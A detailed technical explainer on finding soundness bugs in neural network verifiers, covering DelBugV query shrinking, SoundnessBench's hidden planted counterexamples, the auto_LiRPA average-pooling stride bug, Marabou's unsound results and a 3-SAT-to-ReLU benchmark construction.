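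### Thirteen queries from the 2021 competition

Elsaleh and Katz looked for queries on which verifiers had disagreed at VNN-COMP 2021. They found four suspect verifiers, Marabou, NNV, NeuralVerification.jl and nnenum, and ran the versions that had competed. The final experiment had 13 cases, each consisting of a query, a faulty verifier and a reference, and DelBugV shrank the query in all 13.

| Network | Cases | Neurons before | Neurons after | Layers before | Layers after |
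|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 11 | 310 | 6 to 13 | 8 | 2 to 8 |
| MNIST digit classifier | 1 | 1,306 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Oval21, convolutional | 1 | 9,326 | 12 | 5 | 3 |

Elsaleh and Katz report an average reduction of 96.8%, though the sizes they list give an average of about 97.6%. Reductions ranged from 95% to 99%. Replacing ReLUs in fully connected layers accounted for 66% of the reduction on average, and the other two methods for the rest.

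The layer counts hint at where the bugs are. Six of the 13 final networks have only an input and an output layer, so they are linear functions with no ReLUs. A mistake in bounding or splitting ReLUs can't produce a wrong answer on such a network, so the fault is more likely to be in how the verifier reads the network or the property, does basic arithmetic or reports a witness. One ACAS Xu network kept all eight layers and shrank to 12 neurons by merging alone, which suggests that the bug it triggers depends on the ReLUs.

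Some of the reported sizes are hard to interpret. The MNIST network has 784 inputs and 10 outputs, so removing every hidden neuron would leave 794 neurons, a reduction of 39%, but Elsaleh and Katz report only 11. Either DelBugV also merged inputs or outputs, or the final count omits some of them. If it merged inputs, the property must have changed too, since it sets limits on each input separately. The paper doesn't explain this, so the number of hidden layers is a more reliable guide than the percentages to how simple the queries became.

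The paper gives no running times, but its success rates allow a rough estimate of the number of attempts needed. Each merge removes one neuron, so shrinking a 310-neuron network by 96% through merging alone takes about 298 successful merges. That requires roughly 390 attempts with the best merge order and 800 with an arbitrary one, and each attempt may require running two verifiers. DelBugV first tries replacing a layer of ReLUs because this removes 50 neurons in one attempt.

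The 13 cases cover only part of what went wrong that year. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, count 58 results that conflicted with those of the other tools. Marabou had 26 of them, and judging by its scores, all 26 came from a benchmark of networks with pooling layers. None of the networks in the DelBugV experiment had a pooling layer. The four suspects also included nnenum, for which Bak and colleagues list no conflicting results, but not the verifier Debona, which had 14.

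Bak and colleagues suggested that a follow-up study could find out why the results conflicted. Elsaleh and Katz did not identify the cause of any of the 13 failures, say how many were wrong UNSATs, or report whether any developer had used a shrunken query to fix a bug. Their experiment shows that failing queries can be made much smaller, but it doesn't measure how much debugging time this saves.

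### Losing the original bug

A shrunken query can trigger a different bug from the original query. Suppose the faulty verifier in the worked example also mishandles networks without hidden layers and returns UNSAT for all of them. DelBugV would then have accepted y = 2.5 + 0.5x, since the verifiers would still disagree. The developer would fix the second bug, but the original query would still fail. Rerunning the original query after each fix would show that the first bug remains, but the developer would have to start shrinking again.

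This risk is greater for wrong verdicts than for crashes. When a program crashes, Kremer and colleagues can compare its exit code and error message with those from the original failure, but a wrong UNSAT looks the same whatever caused it. Elsaleh and Katz argue that local changes tend to preserve the bug, which is reasonable for a single step but weaker after hundreds.

Shrinking can also hide a bug that is still there. The verifier may begin with a PGD attack, which tends to work better on simpler networks. For example, y = 2.5 + 0.5x has the same slope everywhere, so PGD goes straight to x = 5 and DelBugV discards the network. Developers can avoid this by turning off the attack, if the verifier has that option.

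Bugs that appear only on some runs can also interfere with shrinking. DelBugV's algorithm runs each verifier once per attempt, so it may discard a good simplification because the bug didn't appear on that run. For example, in 2021 Marabou ran two solving methods in parallel on separate processor cores. If only one had a bug, the verdict could depend on which finished first.

DelBugV's simplifications limit which bugs it can isolate. It turns convolutional layers into fully connected ones, so a bug in the code for convolutions disappears as soon as DelBugV simplifies the layer that triggers it. It also has no method for simplifying pooling layers, such as those behind the auto_LiRPA bug, or smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. Elsaleh and Katz plan to add methods for smooth functions.

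Proof certificates could replace the reference verifier for some wrong UNSATs. A tool could keep simplifying the query as long as an independent checker rejected the verifier's proof, and the rejected branch would show the developer where to look. Isac and colleagues' method for shrinking proofs also cuts checking time by 30% to 88%, which would help in a loop that checks hundreds of proofs, but it adds 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. A rejected proof doesn't always mean a wrong verdict, as with the 77 failed branches in the Marabou experiment.

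DelBugV also needs a failing query to start from, and comparing verifiers is least likely to find one among the hardest instances. Planting a counterexample in the network avoids this problem, because the network's builder knows a valid counterexample before running any verifier.

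## How SoundnessBench trains networks with hidden counterexamples

On the hardest queries, a wrong UNSAT may be the only answer any tool returns, so no other result contradicts it. VNN-COMP would accept the wrong answer as correct. The competition assumes that the verifiers are sound, so it treats a property as true when no tool finds a valid counterexample (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*).

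Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to test verifiers on such queries. They first posted the paper in December 2024, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it a year later. They train each network to misclassify a few inputs chosen in advance and to correctly classify the inputs an attack is likely to try. The correct verdict on these instances is SAT, so any UNSAT answer is an error. The benchmark has exposed bugs in three verifiers, including the pooling error that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared.

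### Two conditions

Each instance is a robustness query on a box of radius ε around an input x₀. The benchmark's convolutional and fully connected networks have only two classes, so h(x) = T(x) − W(x), where T(x) is the score of the correct class and W(x) the score of the wrong one. A planted point x′ is a hidden counterexample if it meets two conditions:

1. x′ lies in the box and h(x′) ≤ 0.
2. h(x) > 0 at every input x that a strong attack returns when it searches the box.

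The first condition makes SAT the correct verdict. The second makes the instance a useful test, because it stops a verifier's initial attack from answering the query before the code that computes bounds runs. If a later attack finds x′, the instance becomes easier, but the correct verdict is still SAT.

A network with one input shows what a hidden counterexample looks like. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and h(x) = 1 + 0.2x, except for a narrow V-shaped dip between 0.97 and 0.99, where h falls to −0.01 at x = 0.98. Three extra ReLU neurons are enough to create the dip. A PGD attack that starts outside the dip moves left, because h falls in that direction, and gets stuck at x = −1, where h is 0.8. The attack finds the counterexample only if it starts inside the dip.

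This dip takes up 1% of the range, so an attack with 1,000 random starts would almost certainly find it. A dip is much easier to hide when the network has more inputs. If a network has 10 inputs and the dip is 1% as wide as the box in each direction, a random start lands inside it once in 10²⁰ tries on average.

Zhou and colleagues mention earlier work by Zimmermann and colleagues (2022), who planted counterexamples to identify weak attacks and so had no reason to hide them from strong attacks.

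### Choosing the points

For each network, Zhou and colleagues draw 20 synthetic inputs with values between −1 and 1 and assign their labels at random. The labels follow no pattern, so the network has to memorise them. Memorisation would make a network useless in practice, but these networks only need to serve as test cases.

Ten of the 20 inputs get a planted counterexample. To create one, Zhou and colleagues move every value of x₀ up or down at random by 98% to 100% of ε, which puts the planted point x′ close to a corner of the box. With ε = 0.2, each value moves by 0.196 to 0.2, so an input that begins (0.30, −0.55) might get a planted point that begins (0.497, −0.748). The distance between x₀ and x′ matters because the network must give them different labels.

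The other ten inputs are regular instances without planted counterexamples. If they were left out, developers would know that every correct answer was SAT, and a tool that never returned UNSAT would look sound. Attacks on the regular instances failed, but counterexamples may still exist, so only the planted instances can expose a false proof. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the competition's first version of SoundnessBench, which lacked this safeguard because all its instances are SAT.

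### Making the network wrong at the planted point

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss. Here the loss is the sum of two parts that pull against each other. The first part makes the network wrong at the planted points. For one point it is

max{0, T(x′) − W(x′) + λ}, with λ = 0.01,

and training uses the average over the ten planted points. This margin objective reaches zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01. (The formula in the paper takes T at the original input instead of at x′. This is probably a slip in notation, since a point is a counterexample only if the wrong class wins at that same point.)

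The usual loss for training classifiers is cross-entropy. With two classes it equals ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m = W(x′) − T(x′) is the wrong class's lead. The table compares the two losses for some invented scores at a planted point:

| T(x′) | W(x′) | Lead of the wrong class | Margin objective | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.300 | 1.900 | −0.400 | 0.410 | 0.913 |
| 2.105 | 2.110 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.691 |
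| 2.100 | 2.112 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.687 |
| 0.400 | 5.400 | 5.000 | 0 | 0.007 |

In the first row the network still classifies x′ correctly, and the margin objective is 2.300 − 1.900 + 0.01 = 0.410. In the second row x′ is already a counterexample, but the wrong class leads by less than 0.01, so a small loss remains. By the third row the margin objective's gradient is zero. The cross-entropy gradient is still about 83% as large as in the first row, and training with it would keep widening the lead until it was large.

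Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead makes the counterexample easier for attacks to find. Suppose the lead can change by at most 20 per unit of distance, where distance is the largest change in any input value. A lead of 0.01 can then fall to zero within 0.0005 of the planted point. A lead of 5 needs a distance of at least 0.25, which is more than the radius when ε = 0.2, so the network would misclassify x₀ as well. The network could still classify x₀ correctly if its scores changed much more steeply, but a large lead that changes this steeply is hard to train and easy for an attack to find by following the slope.

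The margin objective stops increasing the lead once it exceeds 0.01. It doesn't penalise a larger lead, but the second part of the loss then tends to push the lead back down.

### Making it right wherever an attack looks

The second part is a form of adversarial training, a standard way to make networks robust. In each round of training, called an epoch, a PGD attack searches the box around each of the 20 inputs for the change that most worsens the network's output. Training then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the correct class for the changed input. The attack has up to 150 random starts and takes 150 steps from each.

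Ordinary adversarial training uses only the newest change and discards it after one epoch. Zhou and colleagues found that this hardly converges when the network must also be wrong at the planted points, because fixing the newest failure often brings back older ones. Suppose an attack finds a failure just to the left of x′. Training repairs it, but the margin objective keeps the network wrong at x′, and the region of wrong outputs spreads to the right. The next attack finds a failure there, and when training repairs it, the region can spread to the left again.

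Their solution is a sliding window that stores the changes from the last 300 epochs for each input. The second part of the loss is the average, over the 20 inputs and over all the changes δ in each input's window, of

ln(1 + e^(−h(x₀ + δ))).

This loss is also cross-entropy, but with the correct class as the target. Both the left-hand and right-hand failures stay in the window, so fixing one at the expense of the other no longer reduces the loss much. When the windows are full, the network has to classify 6,000 stored points correctly at once, which is easier with a narrower dip. Training lasts 5,000 epochs.

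Zhou and colleagues tested both techniques on their simplest convolutional network, training it five times in each of four settings. The table gives the average number of hidden counterexamples out of ten:

| Radius ε | Input values | No margin objective | Window of 1 | Window of 10 | Window of 100 | Window of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| 0.2 | 75 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
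| 0.5 | 25 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.6 | 5.8 |

Ordinary adversarial training, which is equivalent to a window of 1, never produced a hidden counterexample, and neither did a window of 10. The margin objective matters almost as much as the window size. Without it, the average number of hidden counterexamples across the four settings drops from about 7.4 to 0.7. The evidence for using a window of 300 rather than 100 is weaker, because 100 did slightly better in one setting.

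The results also vary between training runs. The released versions of these four networks contain 36 hidden counterexamples in total, while the averages in the last column add up to 29.4. Zhou and colleagues publish a script for training new networks, but someone who uses it may need several runs to match the released networks.

### From 260 planted points to 206

After training, each planted instance has to pass three checks. The network must be right at x₀ and wrong at x′, and no attack may find a counterexample anywhere in the box. These attacks are far stronger than those used in training. PGD takes 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starts, or five million steps per instance, compared with at most 22,500 in one epoch of training. Zhou and colleagues also run AutoAttack, a standard package that combines several attack strategies. If any attack succeeds, they discard the instance, even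 if the counterexample found is not the planted one.

The benchmark has 26 networks with nine architectures. Zhou and colleagues planted ten points in each network, 260 in all, and 206 of them passed:

| Architecture | Networks | Planted points | Hidden counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer, ReLU | 4 | 40 | 36 |
| Two convolutional layers, ReLU | 4 | 40 | 34 |
| Three convolutional layers, ReLU | 4 | 40 | 36 |
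| One convolutional layer, average pooling | 4 | 40 | 20 |
| Fully connected, smaller | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| Fully connected, larger | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| One convolutional layer, tanh | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| One convolutional layer, sigmoid | 2 | 20 | 11 |
| Vision transformer | 2 | 20 | 20 |

Tanh and sigmoid are smooth, S-shaped alternatives to ReLU. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and computes how much each patch should influence the others. The released dataset has 466 instances, 260 of which are regular instances that passed their own checks. A script converts the instances to VNN-LIB and to ONNX, the standard file format for networks, so a team can run its competition tool on them directly.

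All 260 planted points became counterexamples, so every failure happened because the network had an error that was too easy to find. The two parts of the training loss suggest why planting a counterexample is easy and nearly all the difficulty is in hiding it. The margin objective averages over ten points, so it pushes on each planted point with a weight of 1/10 until the wrong class leads by 0.01. The second part is a cross-entropy averaged over 20 inputs, and it pushes at half strength when the two scores are nearly tied. Even if every perturbation in the window landed on the planted point, its weight there would be only about 1/40.

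Counterexamples are harder to hide in a small box. Six of the architectures were trained at both radii, with ten networks at each. At ε = 0.5, 94 of 100 planted counterexamples stayed hidden, but at ε = 0.2 only 63 did. A larger box gives the network more room to change its output between x₀ and x′. Average pooling accounts for more than half of the gap. Only one counterexample stayed hidden across its two small-radius networks, compared with 19 at the large radius. Pooling replaces neighbouring values with their mean, which may make it harder for the network to respond to one exact input but not to others close to it.

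The benchmark's coverage is therefore less even than one would expect from the total. One of the pooling networks has no hidden counterexample, so it cannot expose a false proof. Another pooling network and one sigmoid network have one each. If a verifier finds that counterexample or times out on it, the network does not test the verifier's proofs.

### Hidden from which attacks?

For two of the networks, Zhou and colleagues measured how far the hidden counterexamples lie from the decision boundary, where the two classes have equal scores. The distances were 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ and 7.3 × 10⁻⁴, both less than 0.4% of the smaller radius.

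Suppose a dip extends 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ from the planted point in every direction, in a box with 25 input values and a radius of 0.2. A random point in the box would land in the dip about once in 10⁶¹ tries, though real dips may be much longer in some directions. A distance of 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ is still more than 2,000 times the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers of the size these inputs have, so rounding an input to 32 bits is far too small a change to turn the counterexample into a correctly classified point.

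An attack can do better than random sampling, and some verifiers did find hidden counterexamples. When α,β-CROWN splits the input region, it may run new attacks on the smaller boxes. Each split shrinks the box while the dip stays the same size, so later attacks have a better chance of finding it. On a fully connected network with four hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN found one when it split neurons and two when it split the input. NeuralSAT did the same. These SAT answers are correct, but those instances did not test whether the verifier's proofs are sound.

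"Hidden" therefore means that PGD and AutoAttack failed with particular settings. Someone who knows how Zhou and colleagues chose the points could design an attack for this benchmark. Every planted point is close to a corner of its box, and a box with 10 inputs has only 1,024 corners, so PGD could start from each of them. With 25 inputs a box has about 34 million corners, and with 75 it has about 4 × 10²², far too many to try. Even with 10 inputs the attack might fail, because at ε = 0.2 a corner can differ from the planted point by up to 0.004 in each value, at least five times the measured distances to the boundary.

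A tool tuned in this way could pass SoundnessBench and still have soundness bugs. Test organisers can guard against this by training new networks, planting the points elsewhere in the box and keeping their locations secret. Zhou and colleagues designed the benchmark so that developers don't need to see the planted points, and anyone can make new instances with the published training script.

### Why the networks are small

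Zhou and colleagues chose networks of moderate size that existing verifiers could handle, because a faulty verifier has to finish before it can return a false proof.

The inputs are tiny compared with a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. The fully connected networks take 10 values, and the others take 25 or 75, arranged as images of five by five pixels with one or three colour channels. The networks themselves are not as small. The larger fully connected one has about 3.1 million weights, compared with 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network.

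Even these networks are difficult to verify. On the regular instances for networks with two convolutional layers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did best, each returning UNSAT on 32.5%. If a sound verifier can't finish on a network, a faulty one may not finish either, unless its bug makes the problem easier, for example by losing a branch or computing bounds that are too tight. A subtler bug could leave the verifier just as slow, and SoundnessBench would not detect it on that network.

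The computation needed for training is another obstacle to larger versions. With 150 starts, 150 steps, 20 inputs and 5,000 epochs, the attacks can require up to 2.25 billion gradient computations for one network. That is practical when an input has 75 values, but much less so for a large image classifier.

These limits leave some of a verifier's code untested. The nine architectures include average pooling but not max pooling, which takes the largest value in each window instead of the mean. The convolutional and fully connected networks also lack residual connections, which carry values past one or more layers in many modern networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the version of SoundnessBench in the 2026 competition includes a residual network and a simple feedforward one. The benchmark would still not reveal a bug that appears only with large images or very deep networks.

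## What the planted counterexamples revealed

Zhou and colleagues ran SoundnessBench on the verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and Marabou. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes, one that splits neurons and one that splits the input region. They tested the Marabou versions from both the 2023 and 2024 competitions because only the older one could handle vision transformers. Each tool had 100 seconds per instance.

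The paper reports wrong UNSATs on the planted instances as percentages for each network, which can mislead. Two networks with average pooling both show 100% for α,β-CROWN when it splits neurons, but one has nine planted instances and the other has only one. Multiplying each percentage by the number of planted instances gives these counts of wrong UNSATs:

| Network | Planted instances | α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | α,β-CROWN, splitting input | NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | NeuralSAT, splitting input | Marabou 2023 |
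|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5, 25 inputs | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, ε = 0.2, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| The other 21 networks | 166 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
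| Total | 206 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 29 |

PyRAT and Marabou 2024 gave no wrong UNSATs. Neither supports vision transformers, so each ran on 186 of the 206 instances.

At least one verifier falsely claimed a proof on each of 39 instances, all from five of the 26 networks. Zhou and colleagues report bugs in three verifiers, which may come from only two separate defects. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed because of the same mistake in a library they share. The cause of Marabou's failures is unknown, and there could be one bug or two.

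### A pooling window in the wrong place

The shared mistake was in auto_LiRPA, which treated every average pooling window as if it moved by its own width. ONNX's *AveragePool* specification lists the window's width (the kernel size) and the distance it moves (the stride) as separate settings.

In many networks the stride equals the kernel size. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, makes them equal if the user doesn't choose a stride, according to the note on a code change titled *Fix export for avg_pool with default stride*. A developer could test auto_LiRPA on many networks built with this default and never see a wrong bound.

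Suppose the two settings differ, and a pooling layer has a window three values wide that moves by two. The layer receives a row of six values, (0, 0, 0.6, 0, 0, 0), each of which can change by up to 0.1.

| | Actual layer | Layer with stride set to kernel size |
|---|---|---|
| Stride | 2 | 3 |
| Values averaged for the first output | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 1st, 2nd, 3rd |
| Values averaged for the second output | 3rd, 4th, 5th | 4th, 5th, 6th |
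| Range of the first output | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Range of the second output | 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.1 |

Suppose the property is that the second output is at most 0.25. Raising the third, fourth and fifth values by 0.1 gives 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, whose mean is 0.3, so the property is false. A verifier with the wrong stride leaves out the third value, the only large one, so it computes that the second output never exceeds 0.1 and returns UNSAT.

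Both versions of the layer produce two outputs, so the next layer receives the number of values it expects and the program doesn't crash.

The documentation for auto_LiRPA lists methods that work backwards through the network to find how much weight each earlier value has in the final result. In the example, such a method should give the third, fourth and fifth values a weight of one third each. With the wrong stride, it would give those weights to the fourth, fifth and sixth values instead.

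A PGD attack would immediately find the counterexample in this small case, because it runs the actual network with the correct stride. The planted counterexamples were hard enough to find that the verifiers went on to use the faulty bounds.

Comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT would not have revealed the bug on these ten instances, since neither tool returned SAT on any of them, but a comparison with Marabou might have. Both versions of Marabou found every planted counterexample in one of the pooling networks, probably the network with only one planted counterexample. If so, Marabou's counterexample would have refuted the other two tools' UNSAT answers.

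Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to auto_LiRPA's developers, who fixed the bug, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Three members of the SoundnessBench team had co-written the 2020 paper behind auto_LiRPA, but even they had missed the mistake until they had an instance with a known answer.

### When a bug looks like progress

The pooling bug also appears to have improved the verifiers' scores. On the regular instances, α,β-CROWN claimed to prove 30 of 40 properties for the pooling networks when it split neurons, but proved only 18 of 40 for otherwise identical networks without the pooling layer. Pooling doesn't seem to make verification easier, since PyRAT proved 10 properties without the pooling layer and none with it. Zhou and colleagues mark the results on the pooling networks as probably unsound, though some of the 30 properties may still be true.

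Marabou 2023 shows the same pattern more clearly. It reported proofs for all 20 regular instances for the vision transformers and 10 of the 20 for the Tanh networks, while no other tool proved any. Without the planted instances, this would have looked like a large advance over every other verifier. Marabou had also reported proofs for every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark at VNN-COMP 2023, and these later turned out to be unsound. SoundnessBench confirmed this known weakness on vision transformers and showed that Marabou could also fail on Tanh networks, which are simpler.

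Marabou's developers suspect a bug in how it interacts with the quadratic solver in Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but nobody has confirmed this. The fault depends on more than the activation function, because Marabou 2023 failed on every planted instance of the 75-input Tanh network but on none of the eight for the 25-input Tanh network.

Marabou 2024 settled none of the 18 planted or 20 regular instances for the Tanh networks, so it gave no wrong answers on them. Its developers may have fixed the bug, or the newer version may run out of time before it can return a false proof.

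### Most runs ended without an answer

This problem affects nearly all the results. The paper gives correct SAT answers only as averages for each architecture. Those averages are enough to recover the exact counts for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, and a minimum for Marabou:

| Tool | Planted instances supported | Wrong UNSAT | Correct SAT | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 206 | 10 | 10 | 186 |
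| α,β-CROWN, splitting input | 206 | 7 | 7 | 192 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 206 | 10 | 6 | 190 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting input | 206 | 4 | 10 | 192 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 | 0 | 186 |
| Marabou 2023 | 206 | 29 | at least 3 | at most 174 |
| Marabou 2024 | 186 | 0 | at least 3 | at most 183 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each found at most ten of the 206 planted counterexamples in either mode, so nearly all the instances could still be used to test the proof code. But most of those tests ended without a verdict.

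PyRAT gave no wrong verdicts on the planted instances because it didn't settle any of them, even though it can finish on networks of this size. For example, it proved 45% of the regular instances for the smaller fully connected networks.

The same bug can also cause wrong answers on one network and none on another. The pooling network with ε = 0.5 and 75 inputs has ten hidden counterexamples. When α,β-CROWN split neurons, it found seven and timed out on the other three. It used the same faulty pooling code, but a developer who tested only this network would have found no evidence of the bug.

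Repeating a run with different random seeds made little difference. Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with five seeds on two pooling networks. On one network, splitting neurons gave a wrong UNSAT for every planted instance each time. On the other, the tool found between 55.6% and 66.7% of the counterexamples, depending on where its attacks started. (The paper says both networks have ε = 0.2, but those networks have only one hidden counterexample between them, so the labels are probably wrong.)

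### How large does a bug have to be?

To measure the benchmark's sensitivity, Zhou and colleagues added faults of adjustable size to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. They used the four ReLU networks with one convolutional layer, which have 36 planted instances in total. Both tools split the input, and without an added fault, neither returns a wrong UNSAT on these networks.

The first fault shrinks the verifier's bounds by a factor α, which is unrelated to the α in the tool's name. It reduces the radius of the input box from ε to (1 − α)ε. It also moves the limits on each neuron towards the neuron's value at the unperturbed input x₀. If the correct limits are l and u and the value at x₀ is v, the faulty ones are

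l + α(v − l) and u + α(v − u).

Suppose a neuron's value before ReLU can range from −0.5 to 3 and is 2 at x₀. With α = 0.25, the faulty limits are 0.125 and 2.75. The neuron now appears to be positive for every input, so the verifier treats its ReLU as active and does not split it. Skipping the split makes the proof easier to finish, even though the faulty limits make it wrong.

The second fault randomly drops a fraction β of the new branches each time the verifier splits. This repeats the bug that lost half of the one-input network.

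Zhou and colleagues searched for the smallest fault that produced a wrong UNSAT on at least one planted instance, and the smallest that did so on all of them. In each cell, the first number is for α,β-CROWN and the second for NeuralSAT.

| Radius ε | Inputs | Planted instances | α for one wrong UNSAT | α for all | β for one wrong UNSAT | β for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 9 | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.62, 0.33 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.43, 0.42 |
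| 0.2 | 75 | 9 | 0.50, 0.48 | 0.75, 0.62 | 0.44, 0.44 | 0.44, 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 10 | 0.27, 0.26 | 0.55, 0.31 | 0.38, 0.39 | 0.40, 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 8 | 0.36, 0.35 | 0.39, 0.38 | 0.45, 0.44 | 0.46, 0.44 |

Zhou and colleagues argue that the benchmark works because it reveals both faults once they are large enough, but it also misses large faults. With α = 0.25, neither tool gives a wrong UNSAT on any of the 36 instances. For 25 inputs, a box with three-quarters of the correct radius contains less than 0.1% of the correct box's volume, so the verifier would leave almost the whole region unchecked and still pass.

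The benchmark detects the fault only when α is much larger than the value that removes the planted counterexample from the search. Every planted point differs from x₀ by at least 0.98ε in each value, so any α above 0.02 puts it outside the box that the verifier checks. An UNSAT answer would then be wrong, but the verifier doesn't return one within 100 seconds unless α is at least 0.26.

Dropped branches have a similar effect. Suppose the verifier splits every open branch in two in each round. If it drops none of them, its bounds must settle half of the new branches to keep the number of open ones from growing. That share falls only slightly, to 44%, when β = 0.1, but it falls to about 17% when β = 0.4. This may explain why the benchmark reveals the fault only when β is close to one half.

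The verifier usually loses the counterexample much earlier. With β = 0.1, the branch that contains the planted point has a 12% chance of surviving 20 splits. In the other 88% of cases, the verifier can no longer find the counterexample, but it keeps working on the remaining branches until time runs out.

These results weaken the evidence from the networks on which no tool failed. As released, α,β-CROWN gave no wrong UNSATs on these 36 instances, but it would also have given none with α = 0.25 or β = 0.35, so a clean result there isn't enough to tell a sound verifier from one with either fault.

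The thresholds don't apply to every bug. The injected faults affect the bounds throughout the network or the whole search, while the pooling bug affected only one kind of layer and still caused up to ten wrong answers. A longer time limit should reveal smaller faults. Smaller inputs might too, since the 25-input networks exposed both faults at lower levels than the 75-input networks did, but attacks may find the counterexamples more easily when the input is small.

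A tester could also check the verifier's internal bounds and branches with a planted point instead of a random input, which could reveal a fault before the verifier finishes. With α = 0.03, the point would already lie outside the input box. If the verifier has not returned SAT and no unfinished branch contains the point, the verifier has made an error, even if it later times out. These checks require access to the verifier's internal state, whereas Zhou and colleagues' test requires only its final answer.

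### Proofs of the rules

Proving that the rules for computing bounds are sound avoids timeouts on hard networks. The developers of *ConstraintFlow* and its successor, ProveSound, also tested their method by injecting errors into the rules. They swapped arithmetic operations and limits, replaced one function call with another, and made rules refer to the wrong neuron. ConstraintFlow's check found unsoundness in every operation it was tested on. A rule fails this check if it gives a wrong bound for any allowed values, so even a small error counts. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* reports that ProveSound found an error in one average-pooling rule in 0.13 seconds but took 23 minutes to find one in the corresponding max-pooling rule.

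However, this approach would probably have missed both problems that SoundnessBench exposed. ConstraintFlow treats average pooling as a weighted sum and takes its inputs and weights as given. In the six-value example, the rule for averaging three values is correct whether it is applied to the third, fourth and fifth values or the fourth, fifth and sixth. The mistake is in choosing which three to average, which happens before the rule applies. A specification can include this step, as in TorchLean's *Pooling operator bounds*, where the rules take the kernel size and stride as separate parameters. But somebody would still have to show that the running program follows the specification.

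ProveSound is even less able to catch Marabou's failures. It doesn't verify rules for tanh or sigmoid, because the logical questions they raise may be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer all of them. If the fault lies in how Marabou uses Gurobi, a proof of the bound rules wouldn't cover it. ProveSound checks separate specifications because libraries such as auto_LiRPA are large programs whose mathematics is hard to isolate from the rest of the code.

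## Networks whose correct verdict is known by construction

Training a network to contain a hidden counterexample is slow and doesn't always work. A tester who instead sets the weights by formula can prove the correct verdict on paper before running any verifier.

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned logical formulas with known answers into networks, so the correct verdict for each network is also known. Troxell and colleagues designed networks that come with a proof of robustness. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University rewrote existing networks into ones that are harder to verify but compute the same function, so the correct verdict stays the same.

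### Turning a logical formula into a network

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three literals with "or". A literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes every clause true. Finding such a choice is a standard hard problem. A classic proof shows that verifying ReLU networks is equally hard by encoding a formula as a network.

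Manino used this encoding for a benchmark called SAT ReLU. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes 100 instances, 50 from satisfiable formulas and 50 from unsatisfiable ones. Each instance uses a fully connected network with one hidden layer.

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the details. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false, and its negation has the value 1 − x. Each clause becomes a hidden neuron that outputs

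ReLU(1 − the sum of the values of its literals).

The neuron outputs 1 if every literal is 0, and 0 if at least one is 1. The network's first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of the clause neurons' outputs, so it equals 1 only when none of them is positive.

Nothing so far stops an input from being 0.5, which is neither true nor false. The second output, y₂, rules this out by adding up

x − ReLU(2x − 1)

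over all the variables. This expression equals x when x is at most 0.5 and 1 − x when it is larger, so it measures the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. The total is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1.

The verifier has to decide whether any input gives both y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0. Such an input exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the correct verdict is SAT for a satisfiable formula and UNSAT otherwise.

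### Why the second output is needed

A formula with two variables and two literals per clause is enough to show how the outputs work together. Its four clauses and their neurons are:

- x₁ or x₂: ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)
- x₁ or not x₂: ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- not x₁ or x₂: ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- not x₁ or not x₂: ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Each of the four possible assignments makes one clause false, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

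| Input (x₁, x₂) | Total of the clause neurons | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) or (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

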